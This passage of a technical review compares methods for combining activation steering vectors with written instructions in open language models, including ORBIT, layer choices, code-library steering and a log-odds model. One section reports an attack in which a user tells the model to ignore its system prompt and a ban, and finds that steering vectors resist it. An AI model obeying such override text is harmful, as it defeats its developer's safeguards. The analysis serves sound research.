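*ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) measured these cosines for five tones at layer 14 of Llama 3.2 3B. The vectors for the concise and expert tones partly opposed each other (cosine −0.45), while those for the casual and empathetic tones overlapped (cosine 0.46). The other figures in the table follow from the formula.

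| Pair | Cosine | Movement along each | Strength needed to move 1 along each | Length of the combined push at that strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise and expert | −0.45 | 0.55 | 1.82 | 1.91 |
| Two directions at right angles | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| Casual and empathetic | 0.46 | 1.46 | 0.68 | 1.17 |

Steering vectors that oppose each other can still reach both targets, but they need higher strengths, which increases the risk of oversteering. When vectors overlap, strengths that suited each one alone are too high for the pair.

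Unequal lengths make the problem worse. If the vectors have lengths $a$ and $b$ and the cosine between them is $\rho$, their sum moves the activation by $a+\rho b$ along the first direction and $b+\rho a$ along the second. Ghasemi and colleagues found that the longest of their vectors for personality traits was 2.8 times as long as the shortest at layer 7, and 1.4 times as long at layer 14. With a cosine of −0.45 and lengths of 2.8 and 1, the sum would move the activation by 2.35 along the longer vector and −0.26 along the shorter one, which is away from the second target. The angle and the lengths in this example come from different sets of vectors, but both are within the range the researchers measured.

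The vectors for the same two tones can also be almost at right angles in one layer and strongly opposed in another, so the choice of layer determines how much they interfere.

The cosine between two constraints' activation differences doesn't show whether one answer can satisfy both constraints. In Gemma 2 9B, Xie's activation differences for all capitals and all lowercase had a cosine above 0.5. Adding both would move the activation further along each direction than adding either one alone, but no ordinary text can be both all capitals and all lowercase.

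### Rotating instead of adding

ORBIT turns part of the activation towards a combined target instead of summing the vectors. For each attribute, such as a tone, Ghasemi and colleagues compute a difference in means, scaled to a unit vector $\mathbf{b}_k$, and a second direction for the largest remaining variation between the paired examples. The directions for all the attributes span a small subspace. ORBIT then splits the activation $\mathbf{h}$ into the part inside this subspace, $\mathbf{h}_{\text{in}}$, and the rest, $\mathbf{h}_{\perp}$.

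A gate for each attribute measures how far the token points away from it:

$$g_k = \max(0,\,-\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{b}_k).$$

The gates weight the attributes in the target direction, and the part inside the subspace turns to point that way without changing its length:

$$\mathbf{t} = \frac{\sum_k g_k\mathbf{b}_k}{\lVert\sum_k g_k\mathbf{b}_k\rVert}, \qquad \mathbf{h}' = \lVert\mathbf{h}_{\text{in}}\rVert\,\mathbf{t} + \mathbf{h}_{\perp}.$$

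If all the projections are already positive, the activation stays as it is. ORBIT repeats this procedure twice in every transformer block.

The following example applies these formulas to the concise and expert directions, whose cosine is −0.45. The starting projections are invented, and for simplicity the activation has no component along the second directions.

| Concise, before | Expert, before | Concise, after | Expert, after |
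|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| −3 | −1 | 3.8 | −0.5 |
| −3 | 1 | 3.0 | −1.4 |

The rotation works well when both attributes lag equally. When one lags more, that attribute takes priority. In the last row, this pushes the expert projection from positive to negative. The gate for "expert" may then open at the next intervention, so the method depends on many small corrections to balance opposed attributes.

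Rotation only redirects the part of the activation that is already in the subspace, so it does little when that part is small. Ghasemi and colleagues therefore offer an optional boost, which also adds a vector for each attribute whose gate is open. On pairs of personality traits in Qwen2.5 7B, unsteered answers scored about 1.7 out of 10, rotation alone raised this to 2.43, and the boost raised it to 3.51. Much of ORBIT's gain here thus comes from adding vectors, though only on tokens that need it.

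The main tests used neutral questions that didn't ask for any of the target attributes, and GPT-4o mini rated how strongly each answer expressed them. The table gives the average scores out of 10 for every pair and trio of the five tones, with no steering, with summed vectors and with ORBIT.

| Model | Two tones: none | Summed | ORBIT | Three tones: none | Summed | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
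| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.06 | 5.72 | 5.94 | 5.22 | 5.49 | 5.79 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.07 | 6.00 | 6.44 | 5.21 | 5.62 | 5.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.98 | 5.67 | 6.09 | 5.16 | 5.74 | 5.65 |

ORBIT does better than the plain sum for two tones, but the plain sum is slightly ahead for three tones in two of the models. Coherence is similar for both methods. ORBIT has a much clearer lead on personality traits such as humour and deception, where it scores 1.1 to 1.8 points higher for two or three traits. It also leads by 0.6 to 1.3 points for a single trait, where there is nothing to combine, so handling interference can explain only part of its advantage.

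The scores are hard to compare across different numbers of tones. Each tone appears equally often among the single tones, the pairs and the trios, so the average score for unsteered answers should stay the same. But in Llama 3.2 3B, it rises from 3.80 for single tones to 5.06 for pairs. The judge may rate a tone differently when it rates several at once.

Averages also hide attributes that lose out. With three tones in Llama 3.2 3B, the tone that gained least actually fell by 0.99 points under both ORBIT and summation. In the three models, ORBIT improved between 39% and 48% of the targeted tones in an average answer. (For pairs of personality traits in the smallest model, the paper gives this share as 57% in the text and 81% in a table.)

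ORBIT's result for the concise and expert pair is modest. In Llama 3.2 3B, conciseness rose from 5.75 to 6.38 and expertise from 7.50 to 7.69. Rotating towards each tone separately and averaging the changes gave 6.13 and 7.69. All these scores are rounded multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests a test of only 16 prompts. If so, the two methods differ in conciseness by a total of four points across 16 answers.

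Asking for more of one tone and less of another produced a much larger change. ORBIT raised the casual score from 1.50 to 8.19 and lowered the expert score from 7.31 to 1.41, but coherence fell ten points on a 100-point scale. Casual answers tend to sound less expert, so meeting one goal helps meet the other.

Ghasemi and colleagues also steered Llama 3.1 8B towards all five tones at once. ORBIT scored 4.90 and summed vectors scored 4.58, but the paper gives no unsteered score for this test. Unsteered answers scored 5.16 when the judge rated three tones, so steering may not have improved the score with either method.

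### One layer or several

Stolfo and colleagues put their vectors at separate layers because van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots had found in 2024 that merging several vectors into one largely failed. That result was for abstract, safety-related behaviours. Stolfo and colleagues didn't try merged vectors for their own constraints, so their success doesn't show that separate layers were necessary.

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, compared the options on writing preferences such as rhetorical questions, emojis and a formal tone. They first tuned each vector alone, at layer 16 or 20, then combined two vectors in several ways. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for each trait and for coherence.

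| Method | Qwen2.5 7B: traits | Coherence | Llama 3.1 8B: traits | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate layers | 51.3 and 48.5 | 40.5 | 55.2 and 50.7 | 47.7 |
| Sum after removing the overlap | 45.2 and 48.3 | 36.8 | 63.9 and 49.0 | 56.0 |
| Average of the tuned vectors | 43.2 and 47.6 | 47.9 | 61.9 and 42.8 | 65.0 |
| Average of unit vectors, layer 16 | 39.4 and 33.5 | 97.0 | 51.0 and 41.4 | 94.5 |
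| Average of unit vectors, layer 20 | 63.0 and 49.7 | 75.9 | 55.8 and 42.6 | 87.6 |

Every method expressed the traits less strongly than steering for one trait at a time, by an average of 16 to 40 points. Only the unit vectors kept coherence above 75, the researchers' threshold for an acceptable answer. The researchers suggest that vectors at different layers amplify each other, whereas the model may be able to balance vectors at a single layer.

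A simpler explanation is that the methods steered at different strengths. Subbiah and colleagues tuned each vector alone, choosing the setting that expressed the trait most strongly while keeping coherence at 75 or above. Many vectors were therefore probably already close to the coherence limit, and the separate-layers method applied two of them at full strength. The unit-vector method used a coefficient of twice the average vector length and split it between the two traits, so each trait got a push of about one average vector length, whereas the tuned vectors had coefficients of up to about five.

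The second row of the table supports this explanation. When both vectors have the same best layer, this method adds them there at close to full strength. Coherence was still poor, and in Qwen it was lower than with separate layers. But the comparison is imperfect, because for traits with different best layers, this method and the average of tuned vectors both become the separate-layers method. When the best layers are the same, the separate-layers method has to move one vector to a neighbouring layer it wasn't tuned for.

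Subbiah and colleagues also report that one trait tends to dominate, especially with unit vectors. The averages show this in Qwen at layer 20, where the traits differ by 13 points. In Llama, the gap is larger for the average of the tuned vectors, at 19 points. Vectors of equal length can have unequal effects because some traits need stronger steering than others.

Results with up to four traits have the same problem of strength. The average of $n$ unit vectors at right angles to each other has length $1/\sqrt n$, and each trait receives $1/n$ of the coefficient. Going from two traits to four therefore halves the steering strength for each trait. In the experiment, trait expression fell as the number of traits grew, while answers steered with unit vectors became more coherent, which is what weaker steering would produce. Subbiah and colleagues conclude that the coefficient probably has to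 rise with the number of traits.

These results may not carry over to constraints that are either met or not. A judge can give partial credit to a text that is fairly formal, but a single capital letter breaks an all-lowercase rule. A small loss of steering strength might therefore make the model fail a constraint that it barely meets, even if it makes no difference to one that it meets comfortably. Some of the writing preferences resemble format constraints, and bullet points were among the easiest to steer in both models. Rhyme and screenplay style were among the hardest, perhaps for the same reason that JSON is hard.

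### A language and a shorter answer

In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) tested a target language and conciseness, a pair closer to ordinary constraints. They also used larger models than the other studies: Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, and Qwen2.5 14B and 32B. They derived the language vectors from texts in English and nine other languages, and the conciseness vector from the same kind of prompt pairs that Stolfo and colleagues used for their brevity vector.

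They tried each vector alone at four layers and five strengths. The language vector worked best at an early layer and the conciseness vector nearer the middle, at layers 6 and 14 in the 8B Llama. They then applied both vectors together on 70 English prompts, each at its own layer and strength. For comparison, they asked the unsteered models in writing to answer in the target language and be brief.

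The joint score is the harmonic mean of three measures: the share of answers in the target language, their relevance, and their reduction in length compared with the baseline answer. The harmonic mean drops sharply if any one measure is low. For example, scores of 0.9 for language, 0.9 for relevance and 0.5 for length (answers cut by half) give 0.71. But the length measure has no target, so an answer cut by 90% scores better than one cut by half, even if the user only wanted a short paragraph.

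Steering with both vectors generally scored below the written instructions in all four models, and the results varied considerably between languages. Qwen2.5 14B did best and Llama 3.1 8B worst. One of the examples of success from Llama 3.1 8B shows how steering can lower the quality of an answer. Given a question about how vaccination protects people and what herd immunity is, the model gave a ten-word German answer that has two grammatical gender mistakes and doesn't mention herd immunity.

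Kang and colleagues link the weaker results to the angle between the vectors, and propose that vectors may have to be nearly perpendicular to combine well. The language and conciseness vectors are nearly perpendicular through most of the network but overlap slightly in late layers. The overlap is greater for languages that need more tokens to express the same text, so it may partly reflect text length.

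This explanation has two weaknesses. Vectors with a slightly positive cosine reinforce each other, so the overlap can't cause the cancellation seen between opposed vectors. The overlap also appears in late layers, while the researchers add the vectors in early and middle ones. When they add the conciseness vector at layer 14, earlier layers have already processed the language vector, and its effect at layer 14 may point in a different direction from the language vector measured there. Another possibility is that a conciseness vector computed from English prompts fits less well once the model has switched to German or Korean.

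### With every constraint in the prompt

Kang and colleagues compare vectors with written instructions but never combine them, and the tests of tones and writing preferences also use vectors in place of instructions. Adding the written constraints could reduce the interference between vectors. Under the target-projection rule, the written instruction reduces the vector's push, from 18 to 3 in the earlier invented example. If the cosine between the vector and the second direction is −0.45, the vector's unwanted effect on that direction falls from 8.1 to 1.35. Vectors with fixed strengths, such as those for brevity and excluded words, would need separate tuning to get the same benefit.

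A model also fails more often when it has several constraints to meet, which leaves more failures for steering to fix. A model that meets each of three constraints 90% of the time meets all three only 73% of the time, if the failures are independent.

However, a vector computed for one constraint alone may not suit a prompt that contains others. Let $\mathbf{x}$ be the residual stream for the base query, $\mathbf{x}^{A}$ and $\mathbf{x}^{B}$ the residual streams with one constraint added, and $\mathbf{x}^{AB}$ the residual stream with both. The difference

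$$\mathbf{e} = (\mathbf{x}^{AB}-\mathbf{x}^{B})-(\mathbf{x}^{A}-\mathbf{x})$$

compares what constraint A adds in the presence of B with what it adds alone. If $\mathbf{e}$ is small, the sum of the two separate vectors closely imitates writing both constraints. If it is large, researchers could compute the vector for A from prompts that already contain B, although they would then need a new vector for each combination.

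*Compositional Steering of Large Language Models* (2026) offers a way to avoid that by learning how to combine behaviours. The method trains one input token to reproduce the effect of each written instruction, and another token to represent combining them. After training on pairs, the combining token also works for combinations that were not in its training. The method puts these tokens in the prompt and doesn't add vectors to the residual stream, but the same idea might work for vectors.

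A test of three constraints would need constraints that a single answer can satisfy, such as using at most four sentences, writing in all lowercase and avoiding a certain word. Testing every combination of the three written instructions and three vectors, each present or absent, takes 64 conditions. Keeping all three instructions in the prompt and varying only the vectors takes eight, which is enough to show whether, for instance, the brevity vector disrupts the lowercase constraint. Comparing steering at one layer with steering at several would require equal strengths and, as a control, random vectors of the same length.

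The main measure should be the share of answers that meet all three constraints, with separate counts of rescues and breakages. An answer counts as a breakage if steering spoils one constraint and fixes none, even if the other two still hold. If steering rescued 8% of the prompts and broke 3%, McNemar's test on about 290 prompts would detect the effect at the 1% level only about half the time, so a reliable test would need considerably more prompts.

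## When the vector contradicts the written instruction

Vectors for different constraints can interfere with each other even when one answer could meet every constraint. If the vector contradicts the written instruction, no answer can fully satisfy both. The conflict can be accidental, as with the exclusion vectors that promoted the word banned in the prompt, or deliberate, as when a developer steers a model away from something its users may request.

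In *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*, Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026) asked three open models for code in one programming language or library while steering them towards another. The models often followed the vector, especially when it pointed towards a widely used language or library.

### How the test works

The models are CodeGemma 7B, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The five pairs of options are Python and C++, PyTorch and TensorFlow (for machine learning), NumPy and CuPy (for numerical arrays), Matplotlib and Seaborn (for charts), and the STL and Boost (collections of C++ tools).

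For each pair except Python and C++, ChatGPT wrote 100 prompts that request one option, 100 that request the other and 100 neutral ones that mention neither. For Python and C++, the experimenters took 162 prompts from MultiPL-E, a benchmark that sets the same problems in many programming languages. The language is clear from details such as the function declaration, and the experimenters removed these details to make the neutral prompts. The "instruction" in this pair therefore seems to be the opening of a program rather than a sentence. The experimenters used half of all prompts to choose the layer, which left 50 test prompts per condition, or 81 for Python and C++.

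The vector is again a difference in means. The experimenters average the activations of the last few tokens of each prompt, then average over all prompts that request the target ($\boldsymbol\mu^{+}_l$) and all that request the other option ($\boldsymbol\mu^{-}_l$). At one layer, they add a multiple $\alpha$ of the difference to every token $t$, including the tokens of the prompt:

$$\mathbf{v}_l = \boldsymbol\mu^{+}_l - \boldsymbol\mu^{-}_l, \qquad \mathbf{h}'_{t,l} = \mathbf{h}_{t,l} + \alpha\,\mathbf{v}_l .$$

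Stolfo and colleagues subtracted the activations for prompts without the instruction, whereas this method subtracts those for prompts with the opposite request. It also keeps the vector's original length, which gives the strength a concrete meaning. The last tokens of a prompt that requests the other option have an average activation of $\boldsymbol\mu^{-}_l$. At $\alpha = 1$, steering moves this average to

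$$\boldsymbol\mu^{-}_l + (\boldsymbol\mu^{+}_l - \boldsymbol\mu^{-}_l) = \boldsymbol\mu^{+}_l ,$$

which is the average for prompts that request the target. But the word "TensorFlow" is still in the prompt, and adding the vector to its activation needn't turn it into the activation for "PyTorch". Later layers can still attend to that word, which gives the written request a way to prevail.

The target-projection rule for format constraints would push harder when a written instruction opposes the vector. With the earlier invented target of 30, a token whose projection the instruction has lowered to −6 would get a push of 36, while a constant push of 18 would raise it only to 12. A written instruction may therefore counteract a vector of constant strength more easily.

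To choose the layer, Rahman and colleagues tried each one on the validation prompts and kept the one that gave the most outputs in the target language or library. They didn't add a fluency check like the one Stolfo and colleagues used. They don't report which layers they chose or which strengths they used in the conflict tests. They give a range of strengths, from 1 to 4.5, only for Matplotlib and Seaborn in CodeGemma.

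Qwen3-32B, a larger open model, labelled the outputs. It gave a yes-or-no verdict on whether each one matched the target.

### How often the models followed the vector

Without steering, the models defaulted to common options such as Python and NumPy when the prompt was neutral, and they rarely wrote C++ or used Boost or CuPy. Rahman and colleagues show the rates under steering in bar charts and describe them in words:

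| Model | Neutral prompt | Prompt requests the other option |
|---|---|---|
| CodeGemma 7B | Strongest effect, often near-complete control | Strong for several major pairs |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Strong, but weaker for rare targets | Strongest effect, and the most uneven |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Weaker and less uniform | Same pattern, but more moderate |

CodeGemma was the easiest to steer with neutral prompts, but Qwen was the easiest to steer against a request. Tests with neutral prompts therefore only imperfectly predict how well steering works against a request, probably because that also depends on how strongly each model responds to the request. The samples are also small. With 50 prompts, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

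Rahman, Guha and Menon's earlier poster, *Understanding LLM Behavior on HPC Data via Mechanistic Interpretability*, reports that in CodeGemma the Python vector led to Python code on 97.5% of 81 test prompts and the C++ vector led to C++ code on 92.5%. The prompts were apparently neutral. The C++ figure is more impressive because models seldom produce C++ by default.

Under conflict, the results depended heavily on the target:

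| Pair | Steering worked best towards | Weaker towards |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch and TensorFlow | Both | – |
| Python and C++ | Python | – |
| STL and Boost | STL | Boost |
| NumPy and CuPy | NumPy | CuPy |
| Matplotlib and Seaborn | – | Seaborn |

Rahman and colleagues put C++ and Matplotlib in neither group. The pattern suggests that the model's default, meaning what it usually writes, matters. A vector for NumPy opposes a request for CuPy but matches the default, while a vector for CuPy has to overcome both a request for NumPy and the default. The asymmetry therefore doesn't show that the vector for CuPy is poor. The two vectors for a pair are exact opposites at any given layer, because swapping the target and the other option changes only the sign of $\mathbf{v}_l$.

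The labels may also explain some of the asymmetry. Seaborn draws its charts through Matplotlib, CuPy copies much of NumPy's interface, and programs that use Boost usually use the STL as well. A program steered towards Seaborn, CuPy or Boost will often contain traces of the more common alternative, and a judge limited to yes or no might count it for either side. Steering worked well in both directions between PyTorch and TensorFlow, which seldom occur in the same program. A script that listed the libraries each program imports and calls would show how much of the asymmetry comes from labelling.

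### Whether the code still works

Rahman and colleagues didn't run the generated programs, and they acknowledge that the judge's label doesn't fully measure whether the code is correct. An override in this study means only that the output looks like PyTorch or Python. The code may still contain errors or solve the wrong problem.

In the strength test on CodeGemma, higher values of $\alpha$ gave more outputs in the target library, but beyond a moderate range the code became repetitive or incomplete. At $\alpha = 4.5$, the added vector is 4.5 times as long as the difference between the average activations for the two requests, so it moves the model's activations far beyond those that either request produces. A program that only imports Seaborn repeatedly could still count as a match.

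MultiPL-E comes with tests that check whether a program gives the right results, so the experimenters could have used them to check the Python and C++ outputs more strictly. This would have taken some work, because the tests call a function by name and the neutral prompts no longer contain the line that names it. For the other pairs, they would have needed to write new tests.

### Four possible outcomes

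The output can follow the written instruction, follow the vector, mix the two or become incoherent. A yes-or-no label merges some of these outcomes, even though they matter differently to a user.

The weaker results for rare targets imply that models sometimes followed a request for NumPy despite a vector for CuPy. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, a vector meant to make Llama 3.1 8B favour the system prompt raised compliance with that prompt from 13% to 53%, but the model kept following the user in two of eight test settings. The code study's main finding is that the vector often overrode the instruction, so that models asked for C++ wrote Python.

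An answer can contain elements of both the written instruction and the vector. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate a probability while steering it towards body positions. The model first wrote about standing, sitting and lying, then wrote that it had made a mistake and explained probability. The new explanation was mostly on topic but included a stray reference to Snell's law, which describes how light bends.

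Broken outputs are easy to mistake for successful steering. In one example from *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition* (2024), steering towards Italian at strength 4 produced nonsense made up entirely of Italian words, which a language detector would classify as Italian. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, one vector gave a compliance rate of 27.6%, about twice the unsteered rate, although 98.3% of its outputs were repetition loops. Of its 768 outputs, 212 were counted as compliant, and at least 199 of those must have been loops.

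### Opposing plain constraints

The closest test with ordinary constraints is in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025). It used the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and Gemma 3 12B and 27B, with 20 rules similar to those in IFEval, such as a requirement to include a telephone number. The user demands that the model follow a rule and tells it not to follow its system prompt, while the experimenters try to suppress the behaviour the user demands.

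To do this, the experimenters train a vector for each rule and add a negative multiple of it to the model's activations. They train each vector on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one that follows the rule and one that doesn't, so that adding the vector favours the first answer and removing the activation's projection on it favours the second. For comparison, they replace the vector with a written ban, placed before or after the user's message.

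Each answer gets three scores from 0 to 2, for avoiding the behaviour, following the user's instruction and writing fluently. A program checks the first, and a language model judges the other two. The table gives the harmonic mean of the three scores in the two larger models:

| Method of suppression | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Ban before the user's message | 0.427 | 0.275 |
| Ban after the user's message | 0.171 | 0.135 |
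| Vector | 0.870 | 0.734 |

When a user tells the model to ignore a ban, a vector enforces the ban much better than a written instruction does. Wu and colleagues note that larger models are more vulnerable to this attack because they follow instructions better, including the user's. A user can't cancel a vector in the same way, because it adds no text to the prompt for the model to disregard.

The vector's advantage depends on the kind of pressure. In another test, the experimenters tried to suppress a topic, such as terms related to apple trees, on prompts rewritten to bring it up. The written ban scored higher than the vector, with 1.297 to 1.035 in the 12B model and 1.258 to 1.031 in the 27B model. When they filled the 12B model's prompt with question-and-answer pairs that broke the ban, the vector did about as well as a ban at the end of the prompt and much better than one at the start.

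The choice of layer also made a large difference in the smaller models. Under the user's explicit demand, the vector scored 0.808 at layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B but 0.557 at layer 20. In Gemma 2 9B, it scored 0.952 at layer 20 and 0.518 at layer 31.

These scores don't measure how often the vector overrides the instruction. If the harmonic mean applies to each answer separately, an average of 0.87 could mean that 44% of the answers were perfect and the rest failed completely on one of the three measures, or that all were mediocre. The second measure is also awkward when the vector and the instruction conflict, because an answer that avoids the behaviour disobeys part of the user's request.

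No one seems to have published a direct test of a vector that contradicts a written instruction on length or language, such as adding a brevity vector to a prompt that asks for a long answer, or a German vector to one that asks for English. The language vectors of Sterz and colleagues did overcome the influence of a question in French, but the written instruction was to answer in the same language that the vector promoted. In *Who is In Charge?*, the system prompt and the user made opposite demands on length, so the vector always agreed with one of them.

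Other papers contain parts of a test for this conflict. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) builds a German vector by contrasting German questions and answers with their English counterparts, but uses it to search for text that reproduces the steered activations. *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (2026) compares steering and extra prompting as ways to correct the side effects of a style instruction. In its task on concise answers, steering lowered adherence to the requested style to 0.37, while the extra prompt kept it at 0.48. So a vector meant only to correct a side effect may still weaken a written instruction.

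A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Experimenters could apply a German vector while asking for an answer in English, then use a language detector to label each line and separate English, German and mixed outputs. A fluency check would identify garbled answers. To test length, they could ask for at least 200 words while raising the strength of the brevity vector in steps. Word counts would show when the answers fall below 200 words, and a quality score would show whether they were still useful at that point.

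### Recovering partway through an answer

The earlier example, in which a model answered a probability question by talking about body positions, comes from a study of whether models recover while steering is still active. McKenzie and colleagues gave five models 38 requests to explain how to do something and steered them with sparse-autoencoder features unrelated to the request, so the vectors conflicted with the prompt's topic rather than with a constraint. They set each feature's strength so that the model's first attempt would score about 30 out of 100 for relevance. Claude 4.5 Haiku then split each answer wherever the steered model explicitly started again and scored every attempt.

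Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers and improved in 3.8%, so about half of its restarts helped. In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, 9B and 27B, fewer than 1% of the answers improved this way. Without steering, none of 7,892 answers contained a restart. The code study used models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, so such open corrections were probably rare there.

To test whether these restarts depend on the model detecting the vector, McKenzie and colleagues had the same model, unsteered, continue the off-topic openings of steered answers. It corrected itself in 7 to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2 to 3% under steering, and about 95% of the unsteered corrections succeeded. Reading the off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, so the restarts don't show that the model detects the vector. Steering makes restarts rarer and less successful.

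A second control asked why the model stays on topic after a restart. In 447 cases, the experimenters compared the relevance of the text after the correction with that of steered text written from other starting points:

| Steered text | Relevance |
|---|---|
| With nothing before it | 8.7 |
| After an on-topic opening of matched length | 30.4 |
| After the model's own correction | 54.5 |

On-topic text helps the model resist the vector, but it explains only about half of the improvement. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the correction itself may provide better context or engage other mechanisms in the model. Selection could also contribute. The paper defines a recovery as a case in which the later attempt scored higher, so if all 447 cases meet that definition, the last row excludes failed corrections. The other two rows were not filtered this way.

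Recovery was most common at strengths slightly below the one that gave a relevance score of 30. Stronger steering led to repetition, which left little chance of a coherent correction. When the prompt told Llama 3.3 70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic, restarts rose from 7.4% to 31.7% of answers, and successful recoveries from 3.8% to 14.8%. About half of the restarts helped, with or without the instruction.

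McKenzie and colleagues counted only recoveries made explicit in the model's output. They tried a broader judge that also looked for gradual returns to the topic, but didn't use it for their figures because it scored such cases much higher than human raters did. Recovery without an explicit statement may therefore be more common than these rates suggest, including in small models.

Recovering partway through an answer helps less when the prompt constrains the whole answer. An explanation of probability can still be useful after a false start. But if the prompt asks for English and the answer begins with a paragraph of German, switching to English can't make the whole answer comply. Similarly, if an answer is already too long, restarting it makes it longer.

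## A model in which text and vector add up

In the experiments so far, adding a vector to a written instruction sometimes raised compliance a lot, sometimes barely changed it, and sometimes made the model disobey. A single equation could account for all three results. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) propose that text and steering vectors each shift the log-odds of a behaviour, and that the two shifts add up.

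### Log-odds and the S-shaped response

If a behaviour has probability $p$, its odds are $p/(1-p)$ and its log-odds $L$ are the natural logarithm of the odds:

$$L = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-L}}.$$

A probability of 50% corresponds to log-odds of 0, 88% to about 2, and 12% to about −2. Log-odds can take any value, so their sum always converts to a probability between 0 and 100%.

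The text's part in the equation comes from Bayes' rule. Let $c$ be a behaviour, such as answering as a certain persona would, and let $c'$ be its absence. After the model has read a context $x$, the log-odds are

$$\ln\frac{p(c\mid x)}{p(c'\mid x)} = \ln\frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \ln\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p(x\mid c')}.$$

The first term on the right is the model's tendency before it reads the context. The second is the evidence in the context, which is positive if the text is more likely to occur with the behaviour than without it.

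The vector's part rests on the assumption that a linear formula, $\mathbf{w}^{\mathrm T}\mathbf{v}+k$, gives the log-odds from the activation $\mathbf{v}$ at the steered layer. Adding the steering direction $\mathbf{d}$ with strength $m$ changes the result to

$$\mathbf{w}^{\mathrm T}(\mathbf{v}+m\mathbf{d})+k = (\mathbf{w}^{\mathrm T}\mathbf{v}+k) + m\,\mathbf{w}^{\mathrm T}\mathbf{d}.$$

The last term doesn't contain $\mathbf{v}$, so the vector shifts the log-odds by the same amount whatever the prompt. If we write $a$ for $\mathbf{w}^{\mathrm T}\mathbf{d}$, the shift is $am$. The probability therefore follows an S-shaped curve as strength increases, with a slope of $a\,p(1-p)$ that is highest at 50% and close to zero near 0 and 100%.

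*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives a similar result for a simplified language model. In that model, steering multiplies each token's probability by a factor exponential in the strength, so the log-odds between any two tokens change in proportion to the strength. In a real transformer, the layers after the steered one are not linear, so the relation can only be approximate.

### How well it fits

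Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation on five sets of 1,000 questions, each about a persona such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. Every question asks whether the model would make a certain statement, and the answer is "Yes" or "No". The prompt first shows up to 128 earlier exchanges in which the assistant answered as the persona would. Evidence from such examples accumulates more slowly than their number $N$, so the full equation is

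$$L = b + am + \gamma N^{1-\alpha},$$

where $b$ is the starting tendency and $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ describe how quickly the examples add evidence. Setting $L$ to zero gives the number of examples at which the persona's answer becomes more likely than not:

$$N^*(m) = \left[-\frac{am+b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

Suppose $b=-4$, $a=2$, $\gamma=1$ and $\alpha=0.5$. Without steering, the model needs 16 examples. A strength of 1 lowers the number to 4, and a strength of −1 raises it to 36.

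The researchers fitted the four constants separately for each model and dataset, using 725 combinations of strength and number of examples, and predicted results at strengths they left out of the fit. Across the five personas, the predictions correlated with the measured probabilities at 0.98 in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B and at 0.97 in Gemma 2 9B. Predictions of the crossover point $N^*$ were nearly as accurate, with correlations of 0.97, 0.91 and 0.97. The equation also worked for Llama 3.1 70B (0.98) and for a task with deliberately swapped sentiment labels (0.96), but less well for traits the models already tended to show (0.87).

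These correlations are impressive for an equation with four constants, but the test was fairly easy. The steering strengths left out of the fit usually lay between ones used in it, and each measured value was an average over 100 prompts. The fits also seem to exclude the strongest steering, where the equation fails. The tasks may also be ones on which steering works well. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that, on Llama 3.1 8B, steering scored 90.8 and prompting 87.9 for personality traits, but steering scored only 51.4 and prompting 89.1 for imitating public figures.

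*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from whole answers as well as yes-or-no ones. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, the researchers compared the probability of an answer that expresses a concept with that of a matching answer that expresses the opposite. The log-odds rose almost linearly at small steering strengths, then levelled off.

It is less certain that the vector's shift stays constant as the model reads more text. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) used vectors to change models' estimates of how often a coin lands heads. In two 8-billion-parameter models, sixteen further coin tosses in the prompt undid the vector's effect, while a neutral passage of the same length left it in place. If the shifts added up, the vector's contribution would have survived the new tosses. But some of these vectors acted only on the last few tokens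 of the earlier tosses, which may make them easier to undo than a vector that acts throughout an answer.

### One vector, four prompts

None of these tests combined a vector with a written instruction. Extending the equation to that case means treating the instruction as evidence that shifts the log-odds of compliance by some amount $t$. If the vector shifts them by $s$, then

$$L_{\text{text}} = b+t, \qquad L_{\text{both}} = b+t+s.$$

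The table shows what a vector worth 1.5 would do at different starting points. In the last row, the vector points against the instruction.

| Log-odds with text only | Shift from the vector | Compliance, text only | Compliance, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1.5 | 88% | 97% |
| −1 | +1.5 | 27% | 62% |
| 5 | +1.5 | 99.3% | 99.8% |
| 2 | −1.5 | 88% | 62% |

The first row shows ordinary reinforcement: the vector removes about three quarters of the remaining failures. In the second row, the instruction alone usually fails, and adding the vector makes success more likely than failure. This would be a rescue if compliance were a single yes-or-no choice and the model always took the more likely option. In the third row, the vector is just as strong, but there is almost nothing left to improve. A vector of strength 1.5 can raise the chance of success by at most 36 percentage points, from 32% to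 68%.

In the last row, the model still follows the instruction more often than not. The opposing vector would need a shift larger than 2 to override it, and a shift of 4 would cut compliance to 12%. When the code models followed a vector for Python instead of a request for C++, the vector's shift must have been larger than the combined effect of the request and the model's default.

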